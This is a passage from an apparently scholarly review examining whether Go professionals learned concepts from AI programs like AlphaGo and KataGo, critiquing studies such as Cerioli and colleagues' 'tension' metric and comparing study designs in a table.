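*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview with David Silver, one of the developers of the Go program AlphaGo, about its successor, AlphaGo Zero. During 40 days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board. It then replaced some of them with its own sequences, which Silver says professionals now study and play in top competitions.

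Professionals who play these sequences have learned moves from a machine, but a player can memorise a sequence without understanding it. Move 37 may be a better example. It was a shoulder hit, a move played diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. Silver says they now regard the fifth-line version as reasonable. That sounds more like a concept, because a player could use it in many positions, but he offers no data on whether players use it in the right positions.

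Shin and colleagues looked for broader changes, and reported in 2023 that professional Go players made better and more novel moves after AlphaGo. Novel moves are useful evidence because players can't have copied them from earlier human games, but they could still have prepared them with an engine. To show that players had learned more than individual moves, researchers would need to find the improvement in positions players were unlikely to have prepared.

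In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measure what they call tension, which is less tied to particular moves. They use KataGo, a strong Go program, to predict who will end up controlling each part of the board. They add a stone at random, see how the predictions change, and repeat this many times. Two areas have a strong link if their predictions tend to change together, with adjustments for distance and for how secure the stones are. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links. It is high when many areas depend on each other, so that one move can affect several of them.

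In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Cerioli and colleagues interpret this as players learning from AI. They argue that players getting better can't explain the rise, because stronger players have less tension in their games than weaker players do. This is reasonable, but professionals may differ from earlier generations of professionals in other ways than experts differ from beginners.

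The timing is a problem for their interpretation, because the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo beat a top professional. Cerioli and colleagues point out that Go programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had appeared by the time the rise began, but those programs were much weaker than professionals. Players might have learned something from them, or professional style might have been changing for other reasons, with AlphaGo speeding up the change.

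The players' spatial habits aren't clear evidence of imitation either. The researchers compared professionals with a mixed group of programs from computer tournaments. The programs play farther from the previous move, closer to the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than professionals do. Since 2016, professionals have moved slightly away from the programs on all three measures. But the strong program Leela Zero is close to human players on these measures, so the comparison depends on which programs we choose. Professionals have also moved closer to strong engines in the number of stones captured.

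Even a perfectly timed rise in tension wouldn't show which concept players had learned. Players might leave more areas unsettled because they had learned to judge when a group of stones is safe, because they had learned to value influence over territory, or just because their opponents had started to play that way. Each of these would raise measured tension. We also have no comparison group of modern professionals who never used engines. The trend is therefore compatible with players having learned many concepts, one concept or a set of fashionable openings.

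### How the designs compare

The table includes the grandmaster study for comparison.

| Study | Control group | Is success independent of the machine's answer? | Test beyond the studied cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues (chess) | None | No, players had to match AlphaZero | New puzzles from the same concepts |
| Brinkmann and colleagues (networks) | All-human populations | Yes, points earned | New networks, but none where the simple rule does worse |
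| Callaway and colleagues (planning) | Practice with other feedback or none | Yes, points earned | Harder and different tasks, and one where the strategy had little advantage |
| Wulczyn and colleagues (tumour patches) | None | No, the algorithm's labels | New patches, half without the feature |
| L’Imperio and colleagues (tumour slides) | None | Yes, patient survival | Whole slides from another country |
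| Delavari and colleagues (retinas) | Non-experts, for the starting level | Yes, the patient's sex | Same kind of photograph |
| Cerioli and colleagues (Go) | None, only earlier periods | No, an engine supplies the measure | Real tournament games |

The two studies with the best controls taught simple strategies to people who had never seen the game before. This was partly deliberate. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people discovered simple strategies without a machine's help, and couldn't learn ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves. They had to adjust the game until the best strategy lay between these extremes. Schut and colleagues couldn't adjust chess, so they could only filter AlphaZero's concepts with a machine student and hope that grandmasters could learn some of the remaining ones.
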